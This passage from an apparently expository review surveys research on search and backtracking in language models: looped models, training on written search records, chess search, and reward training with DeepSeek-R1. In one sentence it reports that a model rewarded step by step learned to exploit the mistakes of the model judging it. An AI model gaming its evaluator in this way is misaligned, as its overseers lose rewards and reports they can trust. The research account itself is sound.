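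### Holding a goal or comparing options

Newer Claude models can represent more than a rhyme internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words that did not appear in the copied sentence: terms for arithmetic, then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven" in layers after that.

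In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to answer "Soccer", but when the researchers replaced the representation of soccer with that of rugby, it answered "Rugby". These experiments show that a model can hold a goal or an intermediate result and use it later, but they don't show it comparing several options, because the arithmetic follows a single sequence of steps and the model had already chosen a sport.

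The strongest sign of search in the rhyming experiments is that Claude had two possible line endings, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as considering multiple possibilities. However, they did not find the model working out how a line ending in "habit" would read and rejecting it for that reason. The model might choose "rabbit" only because it is more strongly associated with the first line. By contrast, in a network trained to play Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues traced the connections through which one path suppresses another.

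Jacopin does use the word "search", and suggests that models search in their first 16 layers and commit to a word only if they have more layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, rhyming words appear in the middle layers and then fade, while in Gemma 2 2B they persist to the output. The hypothesis is based on these two models, and the words that fade may be candidates that the model never evaluated. Jacopin also reports that no later layer corrects a commitment, even a wrong one, so there is no sign of backtracking.

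### Models that repeat their layers

Some designs give a model more room to search without writing. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs one block of layers several times before it writes each token. In a related design, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token. Extra rounds may not be enough for longer searches, since the star-graph limit that Xu and colleagues found seemed to come from training rather than from too few layers.

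The most studied looped model is Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the prompt, four layers repeat, and two more turn the result into a prediction:

hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁, e)  
pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

Here e is the encoded prompt, R is the repeated block, hᵢ is the hidden state after round i, and C is the output layers. The prediction pᵢ is what the model would write if it stopped at round i. Huginn was trained with a random number of rounds, so its output layers learned to decode states from many rounds. Researchers can therefore follow how its answer changes more directly than in an ordinary model.

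Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tracked Huginn's answer probabilities on 260 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. They ran 30 rounds per question and repeated every question with the options in 25 different orders. Asked how starfish are classified, Huginn first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

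Cui and Ye counted a change as backtracking if one answer led for at least three rounds in a row and another then led for at least three rounds and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so a third is a fairer baseline. The new answer was correct in 52% of the changes.

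Huginn's predictions also kept changing for 54% more rounds when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When the researchers removed the correct option, its predictions remained uncertain through all 30 rounds.

This is closer to search than the rhyming evidence is, since the model has several candidates and switches from one to another. But the prompt supplied the candidates, and Cui and Ye did not show how the model evaluates them. Each round might add a little more information about the question, with "fish" leading early because it is superficially similar and "echinoderm" overtaking it later. The leading answer would then change in the same way without the model testing and rejecting "fish". Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by altering the supposed evaluation and checking whether the model rejects a different answer.

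### Whether the extra rounds are used for reasoning

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning in the same model. In a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should represent 6 before 7. The researchers tracked the intermediate result and the final answer in 67 problems that Huginn had solved correctly. Both became likely within the first few rounds, with the final answer ahead from the start. The intermediate result usually overtook it around the sixth round, which might mean that the model was rechecking its answer, but the researchers did not investigate this further.

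Huginn may also be unusual. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer reached their final form in the first round. In a seventh, almost all had done so by the second. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, with 90% reaching their final form after 8 to 11 of its 16 rounds.

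Harder mathematics problems barely changed how often any model switched its leading token, though Huginn switched more often in arithmetic with longer numbers. These averages cover every token in a written answer, including many that are easy to predict, so they could hide switches on a few difficult tokens, like those Huginn made in the multiple-choice test.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many of the models they studied, each layer in the loop settles towards its own fixed state. Each round of the loop also goes through stages similar to those of an ordinary model's layers. This looks more like repeatedly refining one answer than moving between branches, although refinement could still change the leading answer.

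A looped network can do something closer to search when its task and design require it. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a looped network to decide whether one node in a graph can reach another. The network's repeated core had under a million parameters. Each node could take in information only from its neighbours, so information spread one link per round of the loop. Accuracy rose abruptly from chance to nearly perfect once the number of rounds matched the number of links to cross. The network also solved graphs that needed more rounds than it had used in training.

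However, Chen supplied much of this procedure by building the graph's connections into the network and choosing how many rounds to run. A comparison network that learned when to stop barely increased its rounds for harder graphs, and its accuracy fell to chance once the route had eight links.

According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), looped models also remain fragile, and training one can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times larger. In Huginn's case, looping still helps general reasoning only a little. When Lu and colleagues had it answer school mathematics problems without writing any steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 rounds to 4.9% with 32, and it did no better with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved 25% of the problems under strict marking and 38% under more lenient marking.

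## Training a model to write out a search

Huginn gained far more from writing out its reasoning than from running extra loops. Several research groups have taught models to write out a search too, by running an ordinary search program, logging its steps, and training a model on the logs. The trained model can then produce the whole search as one continuous output, with no outside program to store the branches. Because people choose the algorithm that generates the logs, it is unclear from the results how much the model learns beyond copying that algorithm.

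### A search tree as text

A search tree has branches, but a language model produces a single line of tokens. The usual solution is to list the states in the order in which the program visited them and to mark each return to an earlier state. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short Countdown example, in which a depth-first program must make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. In simplified wording, the record is:

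```
Numbers 2, 3, 5. Target 10.
Try 2 × 5 = 10. Left: 3, 10.
    3 + 10 = 13. Wrong.
    10 − 3 = 7. Wrong.
Back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 × 3 = 6. Left: 5, 6.
    5 + 6 = 11. Wrong.
    6 − 5 = 1. Wrong.
Back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 + 3 = 5. Left: 5, 5.
    5 + 5 = 10. Solved.
```

A record of the solution alone would contain only the last branch of the search, so a model trained on such records would have no examples of failed attempts or of returning to an earlier state.

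Even the full record leaves some things out. The program discards any state whose gap from the target is larger than the target, so 3 × 10 = 30 doesn't appear. In Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues chose to write down the states, the goal checks and the returns, but not the heuristic values or the reasons for pruning. They expected a model to develop its own internal version of what the text omits, which later training could improve.

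Length is the main practical limit. A search that starts from five numbers can take 60,000 tokens, but the Stream of Search model could handle only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that exhaustive searches would not fit, so the training data came from heuristic programs that search less and so miss some solutions. This helps explain why 43% of the searches in the data failed.

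### Search records against solutions alone

Two studies from early 2024 tested whether the dead ends are worth including. In the first, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A∗*, used records of A∗, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A∗ always expands the listed state *n* with the lowest value of

c(n) + h(n)

where c(n) is the cost of getting there from the start and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. In a maze, h(n) is the distance to the goal across and down, ignoring walls. The record has one line for each thing A∗ does. For example, "create 0 1 c1 c2" means that A∗ has listed the square at (0, 1), which is one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A "close" line means that A∗ has moved a square from the frontier to the set it has searched. The shortest route comes at the end. Unlike Stream of Search, these records include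 the heuristic values.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on mazes and on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, using a small artificial vocabulary and no ordinary language. All the models learned from puzzles and their solutions, and some also learned from the A∗ records. The records made the training sequences 10 to 100 times longer, but the models that learned from them did much better on new mazes than the solution-only models. Even the smallest, with 15 million parameters, beat a much larger solution-only model. The gap was widest with 100,000 training examples or fewer. Solution-only models needed far more data to match even the worst of the models trained on the records.

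On more than 90% of the test mazes, the search-trained models reproduced the A∗ record and the route, thousands of tokens in all, without error. Small errors therefore do not necessarily accumulate and ruin a long written search, at least in a rigid format where each step follows from the text so far.

Gandhi and colleagues made a similar comparison on Countdown. They trained two models with 250 million parameters for the same number of steps on the same 500,000 puzzles. One learned from search records, including those of failed searches, and the other from a correct solution to every puzzle. On new sets of numbers, the search-trained model solved 51.3% of puzzles and the solution-trained model 25.7%. The "25%" gain in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, and accuracy roughly doubled.

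The search-trained model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it learned from, but its task was harder because it had to generate the arithmetic and each new state itself, while the programs calculate exactly and keep a reliable record of each state. The model made about two arithmetic errors per search.

The search-trained model still has one advantage in this comparison, because its output can include many attempts at a puzzle while the other model gets only one. In later work on the same game, *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on correct solutions alone. It solved 28.6% of puzzles in one attempt and 41.3% when a separate trained model picked the best of eight attempts. Some of the benefit of a written search may therefore come from having more attempts rather than from choosing well where to go next.

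The choice of algorithm also affects the result. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A∗ Post-Training* (2026) describes training two small Llama models on search records. Before this training, the models solved almost none of the test problems when given examples in the prompt. Training on records of A∗ made them more accurate and more efficient than training on records of Dijkstra's algorithm, which considers only the cost so far and doesn't estimate the remaining cost. On the problems they solved, the models searched about as efficiently as the algorithm they had copied, but unlike the algorithm, they did not always reach a correct answer.

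### Improving on the recorded search

A model that only copies a program has little practical use, since the program is faster and makes no mistakes. Both groups therefore tried to train their models beyond the original records.

Lehnert and colleagues did this by selecting shorter searches. They first trained a model on a version of A∗ that breaks ties at random, so that the model would produce different searches for the same puzzle. They then repeated a cycle:

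1. The model writes several searches for each training puzzle.
2. A program keeps a search if it ends in an optimal solution and is shorter than the existing record.
3. The shorter search replaces the old record, and the model trains on the new collection.

The resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A∗ program. No one specified which steps to leave out, but the model had started from A∗, and the selection rule determined what counted as an improvement. Searchformer did not save computing time, because a neural network does far more calculation per step than A∗ does.

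Gandhi and colleagues improved the model in two ways. In the first, the model attempted the training puzzles, and the researchers retrained it on 100,000 of its correct searches. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 points. The second, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches, added about 6 points. Both resulting models made fewer arithmetic errors and found solutions after visiting fewer states.

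The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of 10,000 training puzzles for which the original search had failed. The data came from 12 search programs, with two heuristics and several search widths, so a puzzle could be in this sample just because it had been given to an unsuitable program. On 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve, the models solved about 4%. This is a better measure of how far the models went beyond the programs that produced their training data. The figure is small, but plain copying would not be expected to produce it.

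### One chess model, searching in two ways

Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same chess model to build a search outside the model and a search that the model writes out in its own text. Their study is therefore the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on text about board games. It can list the legal moves in a position with a value for each, and it can write out the position that results from a given move.

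The values come from Stockfish, which scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score *x* into a chance of winning:

Win % = 50 + 50 × ( 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208x)) − 1 )

An advantage of one pawn, for example, becomes a 59% chance of winning. The range of chances is divided into 64 bands, each with its own token, so the model predicts a value the way it predicts a word. It gives every band a probability, and averaging over the bands produces better moves than using only the most likely band.

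**Playing without search.** The natural baseline is a chess model that Ruoss and colleagues published in 2024. It has 270 million parameters and learned from about 15 billion move values, which the chess engine Stockfish computed for positions in 10 million games. The model estimates the value of each legal move and plays the best one, with no program searching further ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. When all its top moves had a winning chance above 99%, however, it could keep playing without ever giving checkmate, so Stockfish chose among those moves.

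Schultz and colleagues also trained their model to name Stockfish's preferred move, so that it could finish games on its own. Without search, the model had an estimated rating of 2923, against 2926 for Ruoss and colleagues' model in the same tournament. Almost none of the positions it reached between moves 20 and 50 were in its training data, so it was not replaying memorised games.

Both models show how much of a search's benefit a network can learn from the search's results alone. "Searchless" here means only that no program runs a search and the model doesn't write one out. The networks could still look ahead in their activations, as Leela seems to do.

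In the external version, an outside program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model up to once per simulation. The program uses the model's move values to decide which branches to try first and to estimate how good each new position is. It mostly follows the model's top five moves but gives every legal move a small chance. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has visited most.

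In the Blocksworld experiments with Reasoning via Planning, the surrounding program supplied the legal moves. Here the model supplies them, along with the new positions and the results of finished games, so the search needs no chess software during play. If the model's output has the wrong format, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity and never returns to it.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Average time per search |
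|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

The gain from 2923 to 3209 is large: under the standard rating formula, the stronger player would score about 84% against the weaker one, counting draws as half. But the ratings are calibrated to fast chess, and a system that takes 12 minutes per move could not play that fast. Stockfish had two seconds per move in the tournament and still reached 3474 at its highest setting. The results are therefore good evidence that search improves this model, but weaker evidence of how it would rank among chess programs under equal conditions.

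**Search in the model's own text.** For the internal version, the researchers trained the same model further on written search trees. The algorithm was minimax, which assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and its breadth, meaning how many moves to explore from each position. In a single call, the model then does the following:

1. It lists the moves in the current position with their values.
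2. It writes out the positions after the best few moves and rates the replies in each.
3. It passes the values back up the tree and names the move that now looks best.

In one example, the model first lists several moves and ranks a move to d6 highest. It then writes out the replies to its top three moves and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move, which was already on its first list.

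In a test on 5,980 positions, 99.6% of the trees had exactly the requested shape. This shows the model could follow the procedure, though a tree can have the right shape and still contain poor values. When the researchers increased the depth and breadth of the trees, playing strength rose with the number of tokens, which suggests the model was using its written search to choose moves.

### Why the chess results do not pick a winner

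The study reports two rising curves, one for each kind of search, but they do not show which kind is better. The external curve measures computation in simulations, each of which may need a new call to the model, while the internal curve measures it in tokens within one call. The searches also differed greatly in size. The largest written tree in the tests had a breadth of four and a depth of two, so it covered at most 20 positions beyond the first, while the external search used up to 2,000 simulations.

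The algorithms also differ, since Monte Carlo tree search can run most of its simulations on a promising line, while the written minimax search fills in a tree of fixed shape. The researchers also stopped games in the internal tests once either side led by 12 pawns. Training on the search records did not teach the model to win quickly, and it sometimes moved pieces aimlessly in winning positions. A fair comparison would use the same algorithm and total computation, and would play every game to the end.

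Both versions depended heavily on existing chess programs. The original training set contained 3.1 billion chess positions and 54.3 billion move values, and Stockfish spent at least one second on each position. Those calculations would take about a century if run one after another. The internal version then needed Stockfish's values for whole trees, and its extra training included roughly four million search records. Few other fields have a program that can supply accurate judgements on this scale. Schultz and colleagues say it remains unclear how to design a good value function for general conversation.

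### Whether the model learns when to turn back

A written search can have the right format even if the model has learned a poor rule for abandoning a branch. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this rule separately in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), mainly on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Suppose one condition forbids A and B from both being true, and another requires at least one of "A is false", "B is true" and "C is false". Setting A to true forces B to be false. If the solver then sets C to true, it breaks the second condition and has to go back and set C to false.

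In these experiments, an ordinary program worked out the forced values and displayed any contradiction. A transformer with about 6 million parameters chose which value to try and whether to continue or backtrack. Whether it should backtrack depends only on the current state, because the same possibilities remain open no matter how the search reached that state.

The researchers trained the transformer on 5,000 search records and then gave it 28,420 pairs of inputs with the same current state but different histories. Its preferred action was the same in only 71% of pairs. It had learned to rely partly on the history, probably because the history and the correct action tend to be correlated in the training records. When the researchers removed the history and supplied only the problem and the current state, the share of problems it solved fell from 16.5% to 4.8%.

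They then limited the model's attention at each decision to the problem and the current state, hiding earlier decisions. Trained on the same records, this version gave the same answer for every pair and solved 93.4% of the problems from the current state alone. An ordinary transformer did equally well when trained on 100,000 separate states without their histories. A transformer can therefore learn the rule, but training on whole records can teach it a different one.

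How the record presents the state matters as well. In a depth-first search, a model must know that it has visited every branch below a point before it goes back up. If that information is scattered through the record, the model has to retrieve each piece separately. With *k* branches and a probability *r* of retrieving each one correctly, the chance of getting all of them right is about

rᵏ

A model with 99% accuracy on each of 32 branches would get all of them right only 72% of the time. Listing the visited branches in the current state solved this problem. The 3-SAT model needed both a complete description of the current state and a block on earlier decisions.

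The successful model recognised only contradictions that the program had already exposed. It is harder to predict, before any contradiction appears, that a branch will fail, and the researchers' attempts to train a model to do this did not help. The researchers suggest that large language models may also be misled by their own search histories, but they tested only small models trained from scratch.

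### Learning to backtrack with a program's help

Yang and colleagues taught the model only the decision to backtrack. Half of their training examples were correct Countdown solutions. The other half contained the beginning of a correct solution, then a wrong step, then a special "backtrack" token. The training objective included this token but left out the wrong step, so that the model would learn to recognise mistakes without learning to make them.

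A program still runs much of the search, though Yang and colleagues describe the method as internalising it. The program samples several continuations and sets aside those with the backtrack token. It can then remove the last step from some of these and have the model continue from there. Finally, it picks the finished solution to which the model gives the highest probability.

| Llama 3.2 1B on Countdown | Puzzles solved |
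|---|---|
| Trained on solutions, one answer | 28.6% |
| Trained with backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9% |
| The same, 32 samples, none resumed after a backtrack token | 70.7% |
| The same, 32 samples, one round of going back | 73.5% |

The second row shows that the backtracking examples barely improved the model's single answers. Nearly all the gain appeared when the program could take many samples and discard those the model had marked as mistakes. Backtracking itself added less than three points. The token was therefore most useful for evaluating the model's own work, which Tree of Thoughts does with separate rating calls.

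The researchers then trained the model on the correct solutions that this process had found. After one round, its single answers were almost as accurate as the full search, and by the third round they were more accurate. The outer search had improved the model's first guesses enough that it could do well without a written or external search. As with AlphaZero, search provided better training examples.

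### Who chose the search

People selected the procedure that each of these models started from. Lehnert and colleagues chose A∗, Schultz and colleagues chose minimax and set its depth and breadth in the prompt, and Yang and colleagues wrote the program that does the backtracking. A search can therefore run entirely in a model's output and still be designed by people.

Stream of Search allowed the most freedom, because its records came from 12 programs and nothing in the prompt told the model which to follow. Gandhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the states visited by the model and by each program, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was highest with a depth-first program, at 0.57, and lowest with a breadth-first one, at 0.27. The model seems to have mixed the programs' strategies instead of adopting one. After further training, both improved versions visited more of the states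 favoured by one of the two heuristics, which measures how close the sum of the remaining numbers is to a factor of the target. The version trained by reinforcement learning also overlapped less with the programs overall. It may have been finding strategies of its own, but it could also have been combining familiar ones in a new order, and the overlap scores can't show which.

The need for search records also limits where the method can be used. Countdown, mazes and chess have exact rules, and programs can search them, but nobody can write a similar program for most everyday problems. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using Tree of Thoughts to produce the first records in such cases. The model would learn from searches guided by a language model's judgements, although people would still have designed the search procedure.

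## Search learned from rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at a set of problems, using a program to check whether each answer is right. It needs no records of searches for the model to learn from. Researchers agree that this training produces long outputs with checking and backtracking, but disagree about whether the reward creates that behavior or strengthens something the base model had already learned from text.

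### From graded answers to changed weights

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It went straight from predicting text to training on rewards. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software picks 32 questions that a program can grade, such as competition mathematics problems and programming tasks.
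2. The model writes 16 separate outputs for each question. The prompt tells it to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between its own pair of tags.
3. A program grades every output. A mathematics answer has to match the reference answer, and code has to pass a set of tests. Correct use of the tags earns a second reward with the same weight.
4. The training algorithm compares each output with the others for the same question, which gives the output's "advantage".
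5. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

The advantage of output *i*, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all of them use the tags properly. The tag reward then cancels out, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, although skills learned on other questions may carry over to it.

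Rewarding only correct answers can favor backtracking, because all the tokens in an output share one advantage. An output that starts with a bad approach but drops it and finds the answer earns the full reward, while one that continues with the bad approach earns none.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not use the value function that an older method, PPO, trains alongside the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same report, explains that a value function would have to predict the final reward from a partial output, which is difficult when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

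### What appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also became much longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. In one output from the middle of training, it tried to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x by squaring both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back to the original equation. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages like this one.

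The reward covered none of this behavior. Guo and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation. That is a little too strong, because they capped outputs at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the cap, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. They also instructed the model in the prompt to reason before answering, though they didn't tell it to check its work, backtrack or compare approaches.

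DeepSeek-R1, which the company released for general use, is a less clear example. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, first-person reasoning, which human annotators had helped to rewrite, and then applied rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects choices made by DeepSeek's engineers. When R1 writes that it should double-check something, the wording and perhaps some of the habit come from those examples.

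### DeepSeek's attempt to copy AlphaZero

The researchers also tried to train the model with an outside search, as was done for AlphaZero. They prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) over the steps, guided by a value model. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

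This did not scale up, for two reasons. There are vastly more ways to continue a piece of reasoning than there are legal moves in a chess position, so the researchers capped how far the search could expand each node, which sometimes left it stuck on a mediocre solution. They also found it very hard to train a value model that could judge partial reasoning accurately, and without one the search could do little to improve the language model.

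Rewarding individual steps ran into similar problems. It was hard to define a step and to decide whether one was correct. When another model judged the steps, the language model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A program that checks only the final answer is much harder to exploit.

These results come from one company's attempts, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not conclude that the methods cannot work. MCTS still helped when the researchers used it with an already trained value model to answer questions, rather than to train the model repeatedly. *DeepSearch* (2025) later combined MCTS with RLVR.

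### Two small models under the same training

The same rewards can improve one base model much more than another. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps with identical settings. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's outputs became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

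To explain the difference, the researchers had another model look for four behaviors in the outputs: backtracking, verification (such as comparing a result with the target), subgoal setting (choosing an intermediate result to aim for), and backward chaining (working back from the target, for example by looking for a factor of 75).

Qwen did all four much more often than Llama before any reward training. Size was not a sufficient explanation, because even Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

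The researchers then gave Llama a small amount of extra training before the rewards began. Most of this training used Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular behaviors.

| Llama's extra training | Result after reward training |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples showing all four behaviors | As good as Qwen or better |
| The same behaviors, but only wrong answers | As good as with correct answers |
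| An empty chain of thought, or filler of the same length as the examples | About 30–35% |
| Mathematical web text rich in the behaviors | About as good as Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with few of them | Limited improvement |

The filler results show that longer outputs alone were not enough. The wrong-answer results are more surprising, because those examples could not have taught Llama how to solve the puzzles. They trained it to try something and move on, and the reward then trained it to do this well.

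The reward also changed how often the models used each behavior. After Llama had learned all four, it used backtracking and verification more and the other two less. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and listed attempts until one worked.

These experiments are strong evidence that a base model's existing behavior affects what reward training can achieve. However, they used one game and mostly 3-billion-parameter models, and the training runs were short, at 250 steps. Llama might have learned to backtrack more with longer training.

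### Where the base model's habits come from

DeepSeek's base model may have learned some of its reasoning from other models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's web data included pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add such text deliberately. The report also says the base model had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning and code, which let it produce plausible solutions that could be selected through rewards.

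The researchers tested whether text from earlier reasoning models was necessary by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-following version. Reward training can therefore produce large gains without examples from earlier reasoning models. Human-written text that shows checking and backtracking may also have helped, however, and the scores do not measure how much the model searched.

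### Giving the base model more attempts

A base model might already be capable of a solution but produce it so rarely that a single attempt misses it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then for that problem

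pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Reward training makes the model much better at A but removes an approach that occasionally worked on B.

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 100 attempts | Trained model, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 80% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Average | 6% | 40% | 93% | 50% |

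The trained model is far better with one attempt but far worse with 100. Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with more attempts, in mathematics usually after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

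With so many attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these and had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. The reversal also appeared in programming, where luck is even less likely because a solution has to pass every test.

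They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's outputs, though this comparison covered only two problems. They conclude that RLVR makes existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's outputs, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. It had learned from a stronger model, so it was not limited in the same way by the solutions it could already produce.

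However, pass@k has a drawback as a measure of learned search. As in the Game of 24, it relies on an outside checker to pick out the correct attempts. A model answering by itself has to detect that an approach has failed, try another and decide when to stop. Reward training could teach it to do this even if the base model could already perform every individual step. But a higher score on the first attempt doesn't prove that the model has learned to search better.

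### Objections to the measure

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@k at high *k* is biased against RLVR. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. It also concentrates the model on fewer approaches, which can reduce its chances of solving other problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, from 64.5% to 77.5% with one attempt, but lowered it from 96.2% to 93.0% with 256 attempts.

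A model can also improve on individual problems while the total falls. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Their method gives every wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes failed approaches less likely even when there is no correct solution to learn from.

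This weakens the claim that RLVR cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve, but does not fully refute it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so it may have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems. The experiments also used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### Longer training and combined skills

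Another possible reply is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale RLVR would eventually take models beyond their base models. When they raised the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at high *k*.

More passes over the same problems are unlikely to take a model beyond what its base model can do. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, going from 5 to 20 passes raised the average score on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7% when the model had one attempt at each problem, but lowered it from 75.2% to 70.6% when it had 256 attempts. The choice of problems may matter more than the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which presents training problems in a planned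 order, can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Because errors compound, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution only about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). At 90%, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. Training on short problems can raise the accuracy of familiar steps enough for the model to solve long problems, even if no step is new. Whether this counts as a new ability or an improved old one is partly a matter of definition.

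### Newer evidence on what training changes

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses at high *k* mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in about 92% of cases. Training can then settle on a wrong approach before a correct one turns up. The paper proposes a method that protects these rare solutions, but does not claim that the method discovers new ones.

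Two other studies fit the view that training narrows and reweights what a model already does. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's solutions to problems it was trained on become so similar to one another that researchers can use the similarity to identify those problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. That result concerns only one kind of representation, so training could still have changed how the model chooses what to try next.

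Reward training teaches the small and medium-sized models in these studies to check and backtrack more effectively, but the evidence suggests that it strengthens habits they already have rather than creating new ones. The experiments provide weaker evidence about the largest models, which have had far more reward training on a wider range of problems.

### A proof that rewards can teach retreat

Training a base model that occasionally backtracks to do so reliably can make a very large difference. Wei and Kim (2026) prove this for a simple maze in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*. They compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given solutions.

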